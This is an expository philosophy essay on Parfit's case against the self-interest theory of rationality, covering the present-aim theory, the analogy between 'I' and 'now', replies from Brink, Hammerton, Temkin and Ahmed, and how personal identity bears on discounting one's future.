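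Parfit asks us to imagine that he is in agony. If he bears the agony for one more minute, it will stop forever. If he presses a button, it will stop at once but come back within a few minutes and last for fifty years. According to the hedonist Egoism of the Present, he should press the button, since that would improve his state of mind now. Parfit calls this view absurd.

The present-aim theory does not imply the hedonist Egoism of the Present, because what a person wants now may lie in the future. If Parfit now wants above all to avoid fifty years of agony, then even on the instrumental version of the present-aim theory he has most reason to bear another minute of pain. He describes the two views as opposite extremes. On the instrumental version, any act could be rational, given suitable desires, while on the hedonist Egoism of the Present, every act is irrational except the one that most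 improves the present moment.

The two come closer if a person's good consists in the fulfilment of her desires. The Egoist of the Present must then ask what is in the interests of "me-now", and Parfit doubts that "me-now" has interests. If it does, they might consist in the fulfilment of one's present desires, and the Egoism of the Present would coincide with the instrumental version.

Even without that assumption, the button is a problem for the instrumental version. Someone in agony may want only for it to stop this instant. The instrumental version then implies that she has most reason to press the button, and so does the deliberative version if she would want the same thing after thinking clearly. Parfit thinks we should accept the critical version, and he does not defend the other two against this objection.

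### Equal concern without self-interest

We can add to the critical version a requirement to care about one's own interests, and to care equally about all parts of one's life. Parfit stipulates that this need not be a person's dominant concern. Anyone who pressed the button just to gain a few minutes' relief would then be irrational, however much she wanted to press it. The consistent discounter who takes 1 unit of benefit in May over 99 in June would also be irrational.

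Supporters of either the present-aim theory or the self-interest theory can therefore require temporal neutrality, so it does not divide the two theories. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observes that many people reject the self-interest theory when it conflicts with morality but still think it a mistake to care less about a later part of one's life merely because it is distant. They can keep that belief without accepting the rest of the theory. Hooker agrees that a critical present-aim theorist can condemn people who put their short-term good before their long-term good. On his account, the two theories disagree about whether a person may care more about something else than about her own good.

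With this addition, the critical version resembles the weaker reading of Sidgwick's axiom, on which Ruth ought to look after her own future, other things equal. She is open to criticism if she goes home merely to avoid the drill, but not necessarily if she misses her appointment to save a stranger. Nor is the composer necessarily open to criticism if she misses hers to finish the opera. The self-interest theory corresponds to the stronger reading, on which both women are irrational if they knowingly make their own lives worse.

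Parfit says only that we *could* add the requirement, and he gives no argument for it at this point. In *Parfit's P* (1997), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that the present-aim theory is a class of theories. Parfit thinks the critical kind is best and rejects some forms of it, but he leaves several open. Some possible forms require concern for one's own future and others do not, so one could be convinced by Parfit's first argument and still not know whether Ruth has a reason to have the filling. Parfit intended to reply to his critics in the collection that includes Pettit and Smith's chapter, but according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Reading Parfit*, his replies became unmanageable and never came out there.

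Parfit holds that if reason requires a desire, a person has a reason to fulfil it even when she doesn't have it. Ruth's reason to go to the dentist would then not depend on what she now wants, so a theory with such a requirement may not seem to be a present-aim theory. But present desires still matter when reason leaves the choice open. If the composer cares most about her opera and someone else cares most about his garden, each may have most reason to pursue what they care about.

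### Reasons without desires

Parfit later gave desires a much smaller role, holding in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) that facts, not desires, give us reasons.

He has to explain why so many people think that desires provide reasons. He answers that we usually want things that are worth having, so we usually have a reason to get what we want, but the reason comes from whatever makes the thing worth having. Wanting something can also mean that we would enjoy getting it or be miserable without it, and those facts also give us reasons. On this view, the hero's reason is that several people will live, and the composer's is that the opera will be great. The strength of her reason depends on how good the opera would be, not on how badly she wants to write it. If it would be mediocre, she can't justify ruining her health merely by saying that she cares about it more than anything else.

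Parfit thought the deepest disagreement was about reasons for having desires. Someone who bases all reasons on desires can tell Ruth how to get what she wants, but can't easily say that she has a reason to want one thing rather than another. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and to try to avoid it. If reasons depended on present desires, a person who didn't care about her future agony would have no such reason, so Parfit concluded that reasons don't depend on present desires.

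Sobel responded to this argument with a rule that a person's later reasons already give her a reason to help herself now. Chappell replies that the rule may give Ruth a reason to act, but not a reason to *want* to avoid the pain. He also points out that the rule treats all later desires alike. If Ruth were going to have an equally strong desire to suffer agony, without enjoying it in any way, she would have just as much reason to provide for that desire. Many people think only the desire to avoid agony makes sense.

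In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Michael Smith rejects Parfit's arguments against basing reasons on desires. In *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, he considers a more demanding form of the view, which bases reasons on the desires a person would have after fully informed and rational deliberation. Parfit's arguments against this form do not convince him either. Someone who bases reasons on desires can agree with Parfit that Ruth should have the filling if rational deliberation can lead a person who is indifferent to her future pain to start caring about it. But deliberation that only corrects her beliefs and her logic may leave her indifferent.

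## Parfit's argument from the likeness of "I" and "now", 1984 and after

Parfit's first argument forced the self-interest theorist to claim that no other concern is as rational as concern for one's own interests. In the seventh chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggests that he can avoid that claim if he says that a reason's force extends over time. Ruth will have a reason in two years to stop her toothache, so on this view she already has that reason today. More generally, he can say that all the desires she will ever have give her reasons now, and that the present-aim theory is wrong to count only her present desires.

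Such reasons would be timeless, like Nagel's, but they would hold only for Ruth. Parfit argues that this combination is unstable.

### Relative to a person and to a time

A self-interest theorist can't say that all reasons are agent-neutral. If Ruth's toothache gave everyone a reason to prevent it, other people's toothaches would give Ruth reasons just as strong, and she would have to be impartial between her own good and theirs. So he has to say that a reason can hold for one person without holding for others. Parfit asks why it can't also hold for a person at one time without holding for her at other times. He calls this challenge the Appeal to Full Relativity, and it consists of three claims:

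- P1: If reasons can be relative, they can be fully relative, which means relative to the agent at the time of acting.
- P2: Reasons must be fully relative. We should reject any claim which implies that a reason can be relative to a person but not to a time.
- P3: Take a claim that contains "I" but not "now", and make a second claim by adding "now". If the two conflict, we should reject the first. If they don't conflict, we may accept the first or not, but if we accept it we must accept the second as well.

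More than one person can have the same relative reason. On the present-aim theory, Ruth and Sam have the same reason if they have the same aim, and Ruth keeps her reason for as long as she keeps the aim.

P1 is the most modest of the three. It implies that a reason's force might not extend over time, which counters the claim that every reason's force does. Parfit supports it with cases of people who stop caring about something they had long wanted. But a self-interest theorist could accept that some reasons come and go and still think that reasons of self-interest do not. Parfit needs P2 or P3 to refute the self-interest theory.

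All three claims rest on an analogy that Parfit describes as purely formal. The word "now" refers to a time in the same way that "I" refers to a person, though times are not otherwise much like people. Anyone deciding what to do is asking, "What shall I do now?" "Here" works in the same way, but we don't need to add it to the question, because a person is in only one place at a time. If Ruth could be in the dentist's chair and at home at once, she would have to ask what to do here and now.

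The three theories treat persons and times as follows:

| Theory | Persons | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | Neutral | Neutral |
| Self-interest theory | Relative | Neutral |
| Present-aim theory | Relative | Relative |

Only the self-interest theory treats "I" and "now" differently. Parfit calls it a hybrid, and thinks that its opponents on each side can turn its own arguments against it. The English philosopher Hastings Rashdall, for example, asked why an impartial Reason should attach more importance to one man's pleasure than to another's. A self-interest theorist can reply that he is asking what he should do, not what Reason should do, and that since he is not the universe, he may take his own point of view. But a present-aim theorist can similarly reply to him that the question is what he should do now, so he may take his present point of view. Parfit quotes Bernard Williams's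 claim that the correct perspective on one's life is "from now".

Williams's remark doesn't show that only a person's concerns at the time of deciding count. Ruth has to decide this afternoon, but she can already see the abscess coming and could give it full weight. The fact that Ruth is the one deciding also doesn't show that she may favour herself, since utilitarians have to make their own decisions too. A self-interest theorist therefore needs some further ground for favouring himself, and that ground must not also justify favouring the present.

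In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit shows how hard this is to find. He thinks the best argument against someone like Ruth is that a pain two years away will be no less painful when it comes. But he calls this argument a "two-edged sword", because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. The self-interest theorist may protest that a stranger's toothache won't hurt Ruth, while her own will. Parfit agrees that a distant pain is no less hers. In his view, this shows only that a difference in time is not a difference between people, and doesn't explain why a difference between people should affect what Ruth has reason to do while a difference in time should not.

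The self-interest theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If reasons can't be relative, as Nagel once argued, then impartial morality is right, and both the self-interest theory and the present-aim theory are false. If reasons can be relative, Parfit thinks we should let them be relative to times as well as persons, which also makes the self-interest theory false.

### Adding "now" to the egoist's claims

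Suppose Ruth accepts the self-interest theory and thinks that her good consists in getting what she wants. She says, "I have most reason to fulfil the desires of my whole life, as far as I can." If we add "now", we get "I now have most reason to fulfil the desires I have now, as far as I can." These claims conflict because today she wants to avoid the drill, but in two years she will want relief far more strongly. P3 therefore implies that she should reject the first claim, which is the self-interest theory.

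She also has to claim that she can rationally ignore desires that are not hers, since otherwise she would have to take account of everyone's. If we add "now", we get the claim that she can rationally now ignore desires that are not hers now. These two claims don't conflict, so if she accepts the first, she must accept the second. But the second allows her to ignore the desire for relief that she will have in two years, which the self-interest theory forbids.

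Other pairs of claims are about partiality. Most people think it isn't irrational to care more about what happens to oneself. The matching claim is that it isn't irrational to care more about what is happening to oneself now. Parfit finds both plausible, for similar reasons. Ruth has a more direct relation to her own feelings than to Sam's, and to what she is feeling now than to what she will feel later. People who have to do a ghastly job often wish that somebody else were doing it, and also that they weren't doing it just now.

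A self-interest theorist also denies that people must always give most weight to what is best for everyone. He thinks Ruth may care more about herself, the people she loves and what she is trying to achieve. By the same test, she need not always give most weight to her own interests, and may care more now about the people she loves now and what she is now trying to achieve. The composer needs this permission to finish her opera if doing so will damage her health.

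Parfit has to explain why this doesn't rule out ordinary moral duties to particular people. We think parents should look after their own children, and we don't usually add "now". He answers that the relation between a parent and a child can't begin or end while both exist, so adding "now" would change nothing. When a relation can end, moral theories do mention the time. A doctor has special duties to her present patients, but not to former ones who have moved to another doctor.

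A self-interest theorist could borrow this answer. The pain of the abscess will belong to Ruth's life and nobody else's, and this is true at every date. If "my children" needs no "now", it isn't obvious why "my pains" does. Parfit could reply that Ruth will feel the pain, and want it to stop, only at one time. That is true, but neither this reply nor the analogy between "I" and "now" settles whether her reasons depend on which pains are hers or on what she wants when she acts.

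The test also raises a problem for a view that Parfit wanted to allow, the critical present-aim theory with a requirement of equal concern for all the parts of one's own life. Someone who holds this view can't let Ruth ignore the desires she will have in two years. If he also accepts P3, he can't let her ignore other people's desires either. He could then say that reason requires some concern for other people as well as for oneself, but he can't require prudence alone.

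### Why Sidgwick missed the argument

Parfit thinks Sidgwick was half aware of all this when he asked the egoist why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. He finds two arguments in that passage, one that depends on Hume's view of the self and one that depends only on the likeness between oneself and the present. Sidgwick first supposes that someone might challenge prudence when it conflicts with "present inclination". This suggests a present-aim theorist's question: why should I aim at my own greatest happiness if that isn't what I now most want or value? But Sidgwick then asks about present pleasures instead.

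Parfit makes three guesses about what went wrong:

- Sidgwick may have overlooked the present-aim theory or thought that it was not a serious rival.
- His hedonism may have misled him. If we add "now" to a hedonist's version of the self-interest theory, we get the hedonist Egoism of the Present. Sidgwick may have thought that view absurd and concluded that the analogy must be wrong.
- He found the self-interest theory plausible, and may not have seen that someone who accepts the analogy can keep part of it.

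The first guess fits the rest of the book, where Sidgwick treats present desires mainly as impulses for prudence to restrain. If the second is right, he made a mistake, but his reasoning is better than Parfit allows. If "I" and "now" deserve the same treatment, then adding "now" to a plausible claim ought to give another plausible claim. Here it turns a theory people have believed for two thousand years into one Parfit himself considers absurd. P3 requires us to reject the plausible claim because it conflicts with the absurd one, but Sidgwick could just as well have rejected P3.

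Parfit can answer with his third guess. He thinks the plausible part of the self-interest theory is the claim that people *may* care more about themselves, and this remains plausible when we add "now". He rejects the claim that self-interest must always come first. But many people also think Ruth is required to give some weight to her future, and a permission to favour herself doesn't explain why.

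### Compensation and the separateness of persons

A defender of the hybrid has to find a difference between persons and times that justifies treating them differently. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink proposes that the difference is compensation. Suppose the abscess is certain, and that the filling would cause Ruth 2 units of discomfort but spare her 10. If she has it, she bears the discomfort and also gets the benefit, so she is 8 units better off. Now suppose she could instead take 2 units of trouble to spare a stranger 10 units of pain. The total gain would be the same, but Ruth would be 2 units worse off unless the stranger compensated her. Brink concludes that compensation is automatic within a life but not between lives. This would explain why Ruth should be neutral between times but need not be neutral between persons.

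The idea comes from a debate about utilitarianism. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend to a whole society a principle of choice suited to one person, and so don't take seriously the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick developed the objection in 1974. People often accept some pain for a greater benefit to themselves. A society can't do the same, because it contains only separate people, each with one life to lead, and is not a further being that bears the pain and enjoys the benefit. A person whom others sacrifice "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

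An opponent can ask whether the parts of a life aren't separate too. Ruth this afternoon would have the discomfort, and Ruth in two years would have the relief. Chappell suggests understanding Parfit's argument by thinking of the deliberating person as a momentary self whom other selves will later replace. This self might well ask why she should make sacrifices for her successors.

Brink answers that even if we treat the parts of a life like separate people, it doesn't follow that Ruth may ignore her future. We might decide that a good life should have equal shares of happiness in each period, or that we should do most for the worst period. Both principles differ from temporal neutrality but are still impartial between periods. Ruth would not satisfy either if she made the worst week of the next two years even worse.

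That is a good answer to someone who wants a fair distribution between the parts of a life, but a weaker one to someone who sees no reason to care about the later parts. The egoist asks why he should give other people anything, rather than how to share his happiness fairly with them, and the momentary self asks the same about the later parts of its life.

Brink also doubts that a momentary self could decide or be compensated. It doesn't last long enough to do anything or to enjoy the results, and much of what people value, such as finishing a large project, takes a good deal of time. We could consider longer stretches of a life, but we would have to choose one. This afternoon belongs to this week of Ruth's life, to this year and to the next three years. Over the week, she makes a sacrifice and gets nothing back, but over the three years, she comes out ahead. Brink sees no good reason to prefer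 one stretch to another and concludes that we should take the whole person. He compares the stretches to the strands of a rope. They overlap, and they have to share a body and cooperate if the person is to carry out any of her plans.

Someone might object that the whole person isn't there to make the decision, because part of her life is still in the future. Brink replies that a nation can go to war or pass a law even though not everyone in it takes part, because some people act for the rest. In the same way, Ruth today can act as the representative of her whole life.

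These arguments make it seem unlikely that the agent is a momentary self, but a present-aim theorist doesn't have to believe that it is. The view that Brink calls "presentism" is the Egoism of the Present, which Parfit rejected. Parfit also said that his argument in this chapter doesn't depend on any view about personal identity. A present-aim theorist can agree that Ruth is one person who will live for decades, that the whole of her makes the decision, and that she will be the one who enjoys the relief. He denies only that her future relief gives her a reason today if she doesn't care about it now.

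As an argument against him, the appeal to compensation assumes what it should prove. If "compensation" means only that the benefit goes to the person who bore the cost, he can accept that Ruth will be compensated and still ask why that matters to what she should do today. If it means a benefit that makes the sacrifice worth making, we can't say that Ruth will be compensated until we have shown that later benefits count now. The comparison with nations has the same fault. A minister ought to serve the whole population because her office requires it, but saying that Ruth today represents the rest of her life assumes that she ought to look after it.

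Parfit accepts that a benefit to a total stranger can't compensate someone for a burden, but adds that a benefit to someone she loves can. If Ruth loves Sam, his relief may make up for her trouble. This suggests that compensation depends partly on what people care about, not only on who gets the benefit. In that case, compensation may not be automatic within a life either, since Ruth doesn't yet care about her own future relief. Brink could reply that this relief will compensate her whether or not she cares about it today. Most people would agree with him, but they already think her future matters.

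Rawls and Nozick were also asking a different question, about what a society may do to some people for the benefit of others. Nozick concluded that nobody is entitled to force such sacrifices on anyone. A person could accept this and still have an excellent reason to make such a sacrifice herself. Brink notes that both assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that it makes sense to balance burdens and benefits within a life.

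Brink's proposal works better as a defence of the self-interest theory. Parfit accuses the self-interest theorist of drawing an arbitrary line between persons and times. The theorist need only point to a difference that can reasonably seem important, and the difference between getting something back and getting nothing is surely one. People who already accept the theory may therefore be able to keep accepting it consistently, though Brink hasn't given present-aim theorists much reason to adopt it.

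### The person who acts and the person affected

Parfit meant his Appeal to apply to moral theories as well as theories of rationality. Hammerton (2016), in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, argues that some moral rules have the structure Parfit objects to and are not defective because of it. The argument depends on distinguishing the agent, who acts, from the patient, who is affected by the act.

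Many people think each of us should keep our own promises, even if breaking one would prevent several other people from breaking theirs. This rule is relative to agents, and Hammerton asks whether it is also relative to times. Suppose Alfred has promised his colleague Marvin a report by tonight. He has also promised five other colleagues work of equal importance by tomorrow, and he hasn't started any of it. He can either write the report and break the other five promises, or do the other work and break his promise to Marvin. Hammerton expects many people to say that Alfred must write the report, because he shouldn't neglect Marvin tonight just so that other people can have their work tomorrow.

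Now suppose that Alfred made all six promises to Marvin. Many people will change their minds and say that he should break one promise to keep five, because Marvin will be better off and nobody else will be worse off. They are following the rule that each person should break as few as possible of her own promises to the same person. This rule is agent-relative and time-neutral, like the self-interest theory. If it is acceptable, P2 is false, and Parfit can't reject the self-interest theory merely because of its structure.

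The opposite mixture is also possible. Hammerton takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which everyone must do all they can for miners who are trapped now, even if more miners die in future accidents as a result. This rule gives everyone the same aim but favours the present. All four combinations therefore seem to have at least some appeal.

Hammerton doesn't insist that the rule about promises is correct, and notes that some people would think it wrong to break a promise to Marvin even for Marvin's benefit. The case also depends on our natural assumption that Marvin would rather have five promises kept than one. Suppose instead that, like Ruth, he cared a great deal about tonight's report and did not yet care at all about tomorrow's work. If Alfred should still do the other work, it must be because Marvin's good tomorrow counts as much as his good tonight, whatever Marvin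 now wants. A present-aim theorist might agree with that about Alfred's duties to Marvin and still deny that Marvin has the same reason to look after himself.

One could also use the distinction between agents and patients against the analogy itself. When Ruth asks, "What shall I do now?", "I" refers to the person who will act and "now" to the time when she will act. But the self-interest theory favours her as the person who will benefit, and she can benefit at any time in her life. The fact that she has to act this afternoon doesn't suggest that a benefit has to come this afternoon to count. Parfit could reply that, by the same reasoning, the fact that Ruth is the one acting doesn't suggest that a benefit has to come to her to count. The distinction therefore weakens the egoist's case for favouring himself as much as it weakens the present-aim theorist's case for favouring the present.

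### Persons, times and places

If persons matter in a way that times do not, we might expect to notice this even when nobody's self-interest is at stake. Temkin (2019), in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, asks whether we should treat space, time and people alike when judging how good an outcome is.

Temkin begins by comparing space and time. He first imagines that our civilisation will last another thousand years while three others flourish in distant galaxies, with only empty space beyond them. The emptiness hardly bothers him. He then imagines that the four civilisations will exist one after another, and that after four thousand years the universe will be empty for ever. This bothers him a great deal, although the number of good lives is the same. He would want our civilisation to make significant sacrifices to keep the universe habitable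 for longer, even if the later civilisations had nothing to do with ours. He admits that this is a report of how he thinks about the cases and hardly an argument.

Temkin separates people from times by describing a population that grows forever. On the first day, one person has a good life and two have bad lives. On the second day, those three have good lives and six new people have bad ones. On the third day, those nine have good lives and eighteen new people have bad ones. This pattern continues without end, and everyone lives for a hundred years. In a second outcome, good and bad are swapped, so new people have one good day and then a bad life.

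The second outcome looks better on every day, because more people have good lives than bad ones. But for each person the first outcome is far better. Nobody in it has more than one bad day, and everyone has nearly a century or more of good ones. Many people would accept that an outcome is better if it is better at every time, and also that it is better if it is better for every person. Temkin had started with these two principles, but in this case they can't both be right. He thinks the principle about persons clearly gives the correct answer.

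The two principles conflict here only because the population never stops growing. If the world ended on any day, two-thirds of all the people who had ever lived would have appeared that day, and in the first outcome they would have had only a bad day. We might hesitate to draw lessons for ordinary life from such a case. Temkin also doesn't think that people always take priority. He suggests that it may be good for each period of history to contain flourishing lives, beyond the good this does for the people who live them.

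Parfit could accept all of this, since he compared the words "I" and "now", which we use when we decide what to do, and never claimed that times are like people. Temkin is judging outcomes from no particular person's point of view. But Temkin's case gives Brink some support. We think the century that follows easily makes up for the bad day because the same person has both. We don't feel that one person's good day makes up for another person's bad one just because both fall on the same date.

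How much support it gives may depend on what makes someone the same person over time. Temkin mentions a series of cases by a philosopher named Campbell. On some theories of personal identity, the principle about times should take precedence over the principle about persons in these cases. Temkin does not favour those theories, but he thinks Campbell's arguments are compelling for anyone who does. Parfit held a theory of this general kind.

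## Personal identity and the weight of one's future, 1971 to the present

Parfit wanted his comparison of "I" and "now" to work whatever persons turn out to be, but he had another argument against the self-interest theory that does depend on what persons are. Suppose Ruth at thirty and Ruth at seventy are the same person only because a long series of memories, intentions and habits links one to the other. If few of those links span the whole forty years, perhaps Ruth at thirty may reasonably care less about what happens to her at seventy. Sidgwick had come close to this idea when he mentioned Hume's view of the self, and Parfit worked on it from 1971.

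### What makes someone the same person

In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) contrasts two views of what it takes for a person to go on existing. On the Simple View, being the same person is a fact beyond any continuity of body and mind, and it holds either completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which he later called reductionism, being the same person consists only in those continuities.

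Parfit compares people to nations. Someone might ask whether England was the same nation after 1066. Once we know what happened to its people, territory, laws and language, we know everything there is to know, and we can answer either way without making a mistake. He thinks the same is true of people, although most of us believe otherwise. If I am about to lose consciousness and ask whether I will ever wake up, I find it hard to believe there might be no answer.

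His argument uses two terms, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times. Ruth has such a link to last year if she remembers something she did then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or character trait from then. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness, where "strong" means roughly at least half as many direct links as normally hold from one day to the next. At seventy, Ruth may have forgotten nearly everything about the year she turned thirty and given up all the plans she had then, but she is still continuous with herself at thirty because each year in between has strong links to the next. Unlike continuity, which either holds or does not, connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens with time.

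Parfit argues that continuity can't be all we care about. He imagines learning that in two days he will remember only the experiences he will have tomorrow. The chain of memory would be unbroken, yet most people would be very sorry to lose all their memories of their past. Most people would also mind losing their love for their friends, even if it faded too gradually to break continuity.

### One person becoming two

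In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit used an imaginary operation to argue against the view that being the same person is what matters. On this view, which a reductionist could hold, Ruth should care about the woman of seventy because that woman will be Ruth.

Suppose surgeons divide Ruth's brain and put each half into a new body. Two women wake up, each with Ruth's character and apparent memories. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so Ruth would presumably survive if only one half were transplanted successfully. It is strange to say that she has died because the other transplant worked as well. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" But nothing could make her one of the women rather than the other, since the two are exactly alike. And she can hardly be both, because they could live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognise each other if they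 met.

Parfit concludes that Ruth is neither woman, but that this shouldn't bother her. Her relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed, in which case she would have survived. Regarding the operation as death would be like regarding a drug that doubles one's years of life as death, except that after the operation the extra years run side by side. As Parfit (1993) later put it, one person can't be identical with two, but what matters in survival need not be limited to one. He therefore thinks that what matters is connectedness and continuity, not identity.

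*Parfit on Division* objects that Parfit never rules out another answer. It suggests that our ordinary rules for counting people may not determine whether Ruth is one of the women, both or neither, and that we could accept this. The objection seems right, but it does little damage to Parfit's view, since he already thinks that the question is empty and that Ruth's prospects are equally good however we answer it.

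David Lewis's reply was more threatening. He held that the case involves two people from the start, who share their early life as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac. On this view, each survives as one person, and identity can still be what matters. Parfit responded that the present stage of one of these people is linked to the later stage of the other, since they share the present stage, and yet they are different people.

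A believer in the Simple View can reject the whole description and say that Ruth wakes up as one of the women or as neither, and that there is a fact about which of these happens, even if nobody could ever discover it.

### Whether one has any reason for special concern

Several philosophers thought reductionism had a much more drastic consequence. If only these continuities connect Ruth to the woman with the abscess, they said, she has no reason to be specially concerned about that woman's pain. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. Some of its supporters, such as Richard Swinburne, used it to argue against reductionism, while others, such as John Perry, were reductionists. On Perry's view, Ruth has some reason to prevent the abscess because she has some reason to prevent anyone's pain. She has no further reason to prevent it because the pain will be hers, unless it would interfere with something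 she is now trying to do.

In 1982 Parfit thought the claim too strong. He compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to the moon. While we believe in the further fact, the continuities seem faint, like the moon by day. Once we stop believing in it, they may dominate, as the moon may dominate the night sky. He withdrew this reply in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone who thinks that only the further fact gives us reasons can answer that "Night is not day".

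Parfit also considered an argument from love. We have reasons to care specially about our children that don't depend on our being the same person as they are, so the relations that link us to our own futures might give us reasons too. But a supporter of the Extreme Claim will ask why we should care now about what will later happen to our children, which raises the original question again. Parfit also suspected that anticipation makes a difference. He might be more upset to hear that someone he loved would be in pain than to hear that he himself would be, but he would not anticipate that pain in the way he anticipates his own.

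Parfit concluded that the Extreme Claim can be defensibly accepted or denied. He reported that he became less concerned about his own future when he became a reductionist, though he still cared about it far more than about a stranger's. He thought evolution would give us such concern whether or not we had reason for it, so the fact that everyone has it is no evidence that it is justified.

The self-interest theory therefore survives, if only because the case against it is inconclusive. In his main argument, he grants that Ruth has reason to care about her future and asks only whether she must care about all of it equally.

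### Caring less when the links are weaker

The 1982 argument has two premises:

1. One of the relations that make up personal identity, psychological connectedness, holds to different degrees over different periods.
2. If a relation that matters is weaker in one case than in another, a person can treat it as mattering less there without being irrational.

So Ruth need not be irrational if she cares less about the parts of her future she is less closely linked to. Parfit supports the second premise with examples such as friendship and complicity in a crime. Nobody thinks it irrational to care less about a slight friendship than a close one.

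Shelly Kagan pointed out that this isn't enough, because if connectedness is an exception to the general rule, we can't use the rule to show that it isn't one. Parfit agreed. In 1984 he argued more directly that Ruth has two grounds for caring about her future, connectedness and continuity, and that it can't be irrational for her to care less when one of them is weaker. This argument is better, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that any ordinary amount of connectedness is a sufficient ground for full concern, just as a narrow pass in an exam is still a pass. Parfit accepted that we may treat some relations this way, but he denied that reason requires us to treat connectedness this way.

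Parfit accepts the obvious objection that all of Ruth's future is equally hers, but he considers this trivial. Suppose he leaves most of his money to his children and his cousins complain that they are equally his relatives. This is true in one sense, but in that sense, as Darwin showed, the birds outside his window are also his relatives, and this is no argument for equal shares. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because some relatives are closer than others, whereas Ruth's old age is in no sense less hers than her middle age. But the relation between Ruth now and Ruth later does vary, and he thinks her concern depends on that relation.

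Parfit assumes throughout that it may well be irrational to care less about something merely because it is later. His discount rate applies instead to weakening psychological connections. Suppose Ruth faces a future pain of 10 units. If she discounts for time, she takes off a tenth for each year of delay. If she discounts for connectedness, she multiplies the pain by the share of her present psychological connections that will remain when the pain comes.

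| When the pain comes | Links remaining | Weight if she discounts for time | Weight if she discounts for connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years, after an ordinary stretch of life | 95% | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| In 2 years, after a conversion that changes her character and aims | 40% | 8.1 | 4 |
| In 40 years, after an ordinary life | 30% | 0.15 | 3 |
| In 40 years, after an unusually settled life | 80% | 0.15 | 8 |

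The time discounter weighs a future pain only by how far away it is. Someone who discounts only by how much of her present self will be left at the time may care more about a pain in forty years than about one in two years.

The argument therefore doesn't justify Ruth's skipping the filling. Her character and plans will hardly change in two years, and 9.5 units of pain far outweigh 2 units of discomfort. Even the conversion wouldn't be enough, since the filling would stop being worth it only if fewer than a fifth of her links survived. This kind of discounting matters for pensions and smoking, but Parfit himself says it will seldom apply to the near future.

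Even there it may matter less than he suggests. He holds that continuity counts as well as connectedness, that neither matters more, and that continuity lasts as long as the person does. If we give each half the weight, the pain in forty years counts for 6.5 rather than 3, and the same pain would never count for less than 5 at any point in Ruth's future. With this weighting, a boy who accepted a painful death at sixty-five for the pleasure of smoking would still lose more than he gained.

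### Memories fade faster than character

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that anyone who discounts as Parfit permits will be open to exploitation, because different psychological links weaken at different rates. Suppose that each day his imaginary agent, Alice, loses half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining character traits that still connect her with today, and that both kinds of link count equally. Ahmed chose unrealistically fast rates to keep the sums short. Alice now values a benefit two days away at 68 per cent of the same benefit tomorrow, but one three days away at 72 per cent of one two days away. As the short-lived links disappear, the durable ones make up more of what is left, so each further day of delay reduces the benefit's value by a smaller proportion. If all the links decayed at the same rate, Alice would be an exponential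 discounter and would never reverse a plan. Because they decay at different rates, her preferences can reverse like those of Ruth, the hyperbolic discounter.

Ahmed uses steeper figures to show how this could leave Alice worse off. She expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday to get 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 on Thursday to get back 10 on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day instead of 60.

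The trader with the vouchers relied on Ruth's failure to foresee her change of mind, but Alice can lose even if she foresees everything. She knows on Monday that she will accept Tuesday's offer in any case. If she refuses Monday's offer, she will end up with 70 and 20, which is worse by Monday's standards than 50 and 50. Adding continuity as a further fixed ground for concern doesn't help either, because it has the same effect as adding one permanent link.

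Parfit's defenders can reply, as others did to the earlier money pump, that choices made at different times need not be consistent. They have somewhat better grounds for this reply, since they think a person's stages may be only loosely connected. But the reply is strongest for stages decades apart. If connectedness fades at a realistic rate, a person's successive days would be closely connected. Her preferences could still reverse from one day to the next, though she would lose much less as a result.

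### Imprudence as a moral wrong

Parfit thinks we need some way of criticising great imprudence like the young smoker's, which he calls "always sad, and often (as in the case of smoking) tragic". Earlier in *Reasons and Persons*, he had suggested that a critical present-aim theory could require equal concern for all parts of one's life. He now says that such a theory can forbid discounting for time, but can't defensibly forbid discounting for connectedness.

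Parfit's solution is to extend morality to cover how we treat our future selves. The boy who starts to smoke hardly identifies with the man who will be ill fifty years later, and thinks of him much as he thinks of his friends' elderly parents. We would condemn the boy for imposing a painful death on one of those parents, and Parfit thinks we should also condemn him for imposing it on his later self. Future selves, like future generations, can be harmed but have no vote. Harming them might be wrong because it adds to the total suffering, whoever suffers it, or because it neglects a special duty to oneself, like a parent's duty to a child.

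Bernard Williams, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, wrote that feckless readers who had hoped for liberation would be disappointed to find imprudence "not irrational but immoral". This could also expose them to interference, since we generally let people act foolishly at their own expense but think we may stop them from seriously wronging others. Parfit accepts that his view strengthens the case for coercing people for their own good, though he adds that people often learn best from their own mistakes and that outsiders may not be able to tell what is a mistake.

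The proposal also changes the kind of reason Ruth has. If causing the abscess is wrong because it adds to the world's suffering, she has the same reason to prevent her own abscess as to prevent Sam's. A special duty to herself would be closer to what people mean by prudence. But people can usually release others from duties owed to them, and it isn't clear who could release Ruth, because the woman who will have the toothache can't yet agree to anything.

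### Brink on the parts of a life

In reply to Parfit, Brink argues in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that if weaker connections to one's future self mean less reason for concern, people have less prudential reason to improve themselves the more thorough the improvement would be. An addict who gives up drugs will lose the habits, friends and desires around which he has built his life, and a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance will lose even more. Brink thinks discounting by connectedness gets this backwards, since improving oneself is a central demand of prudence.

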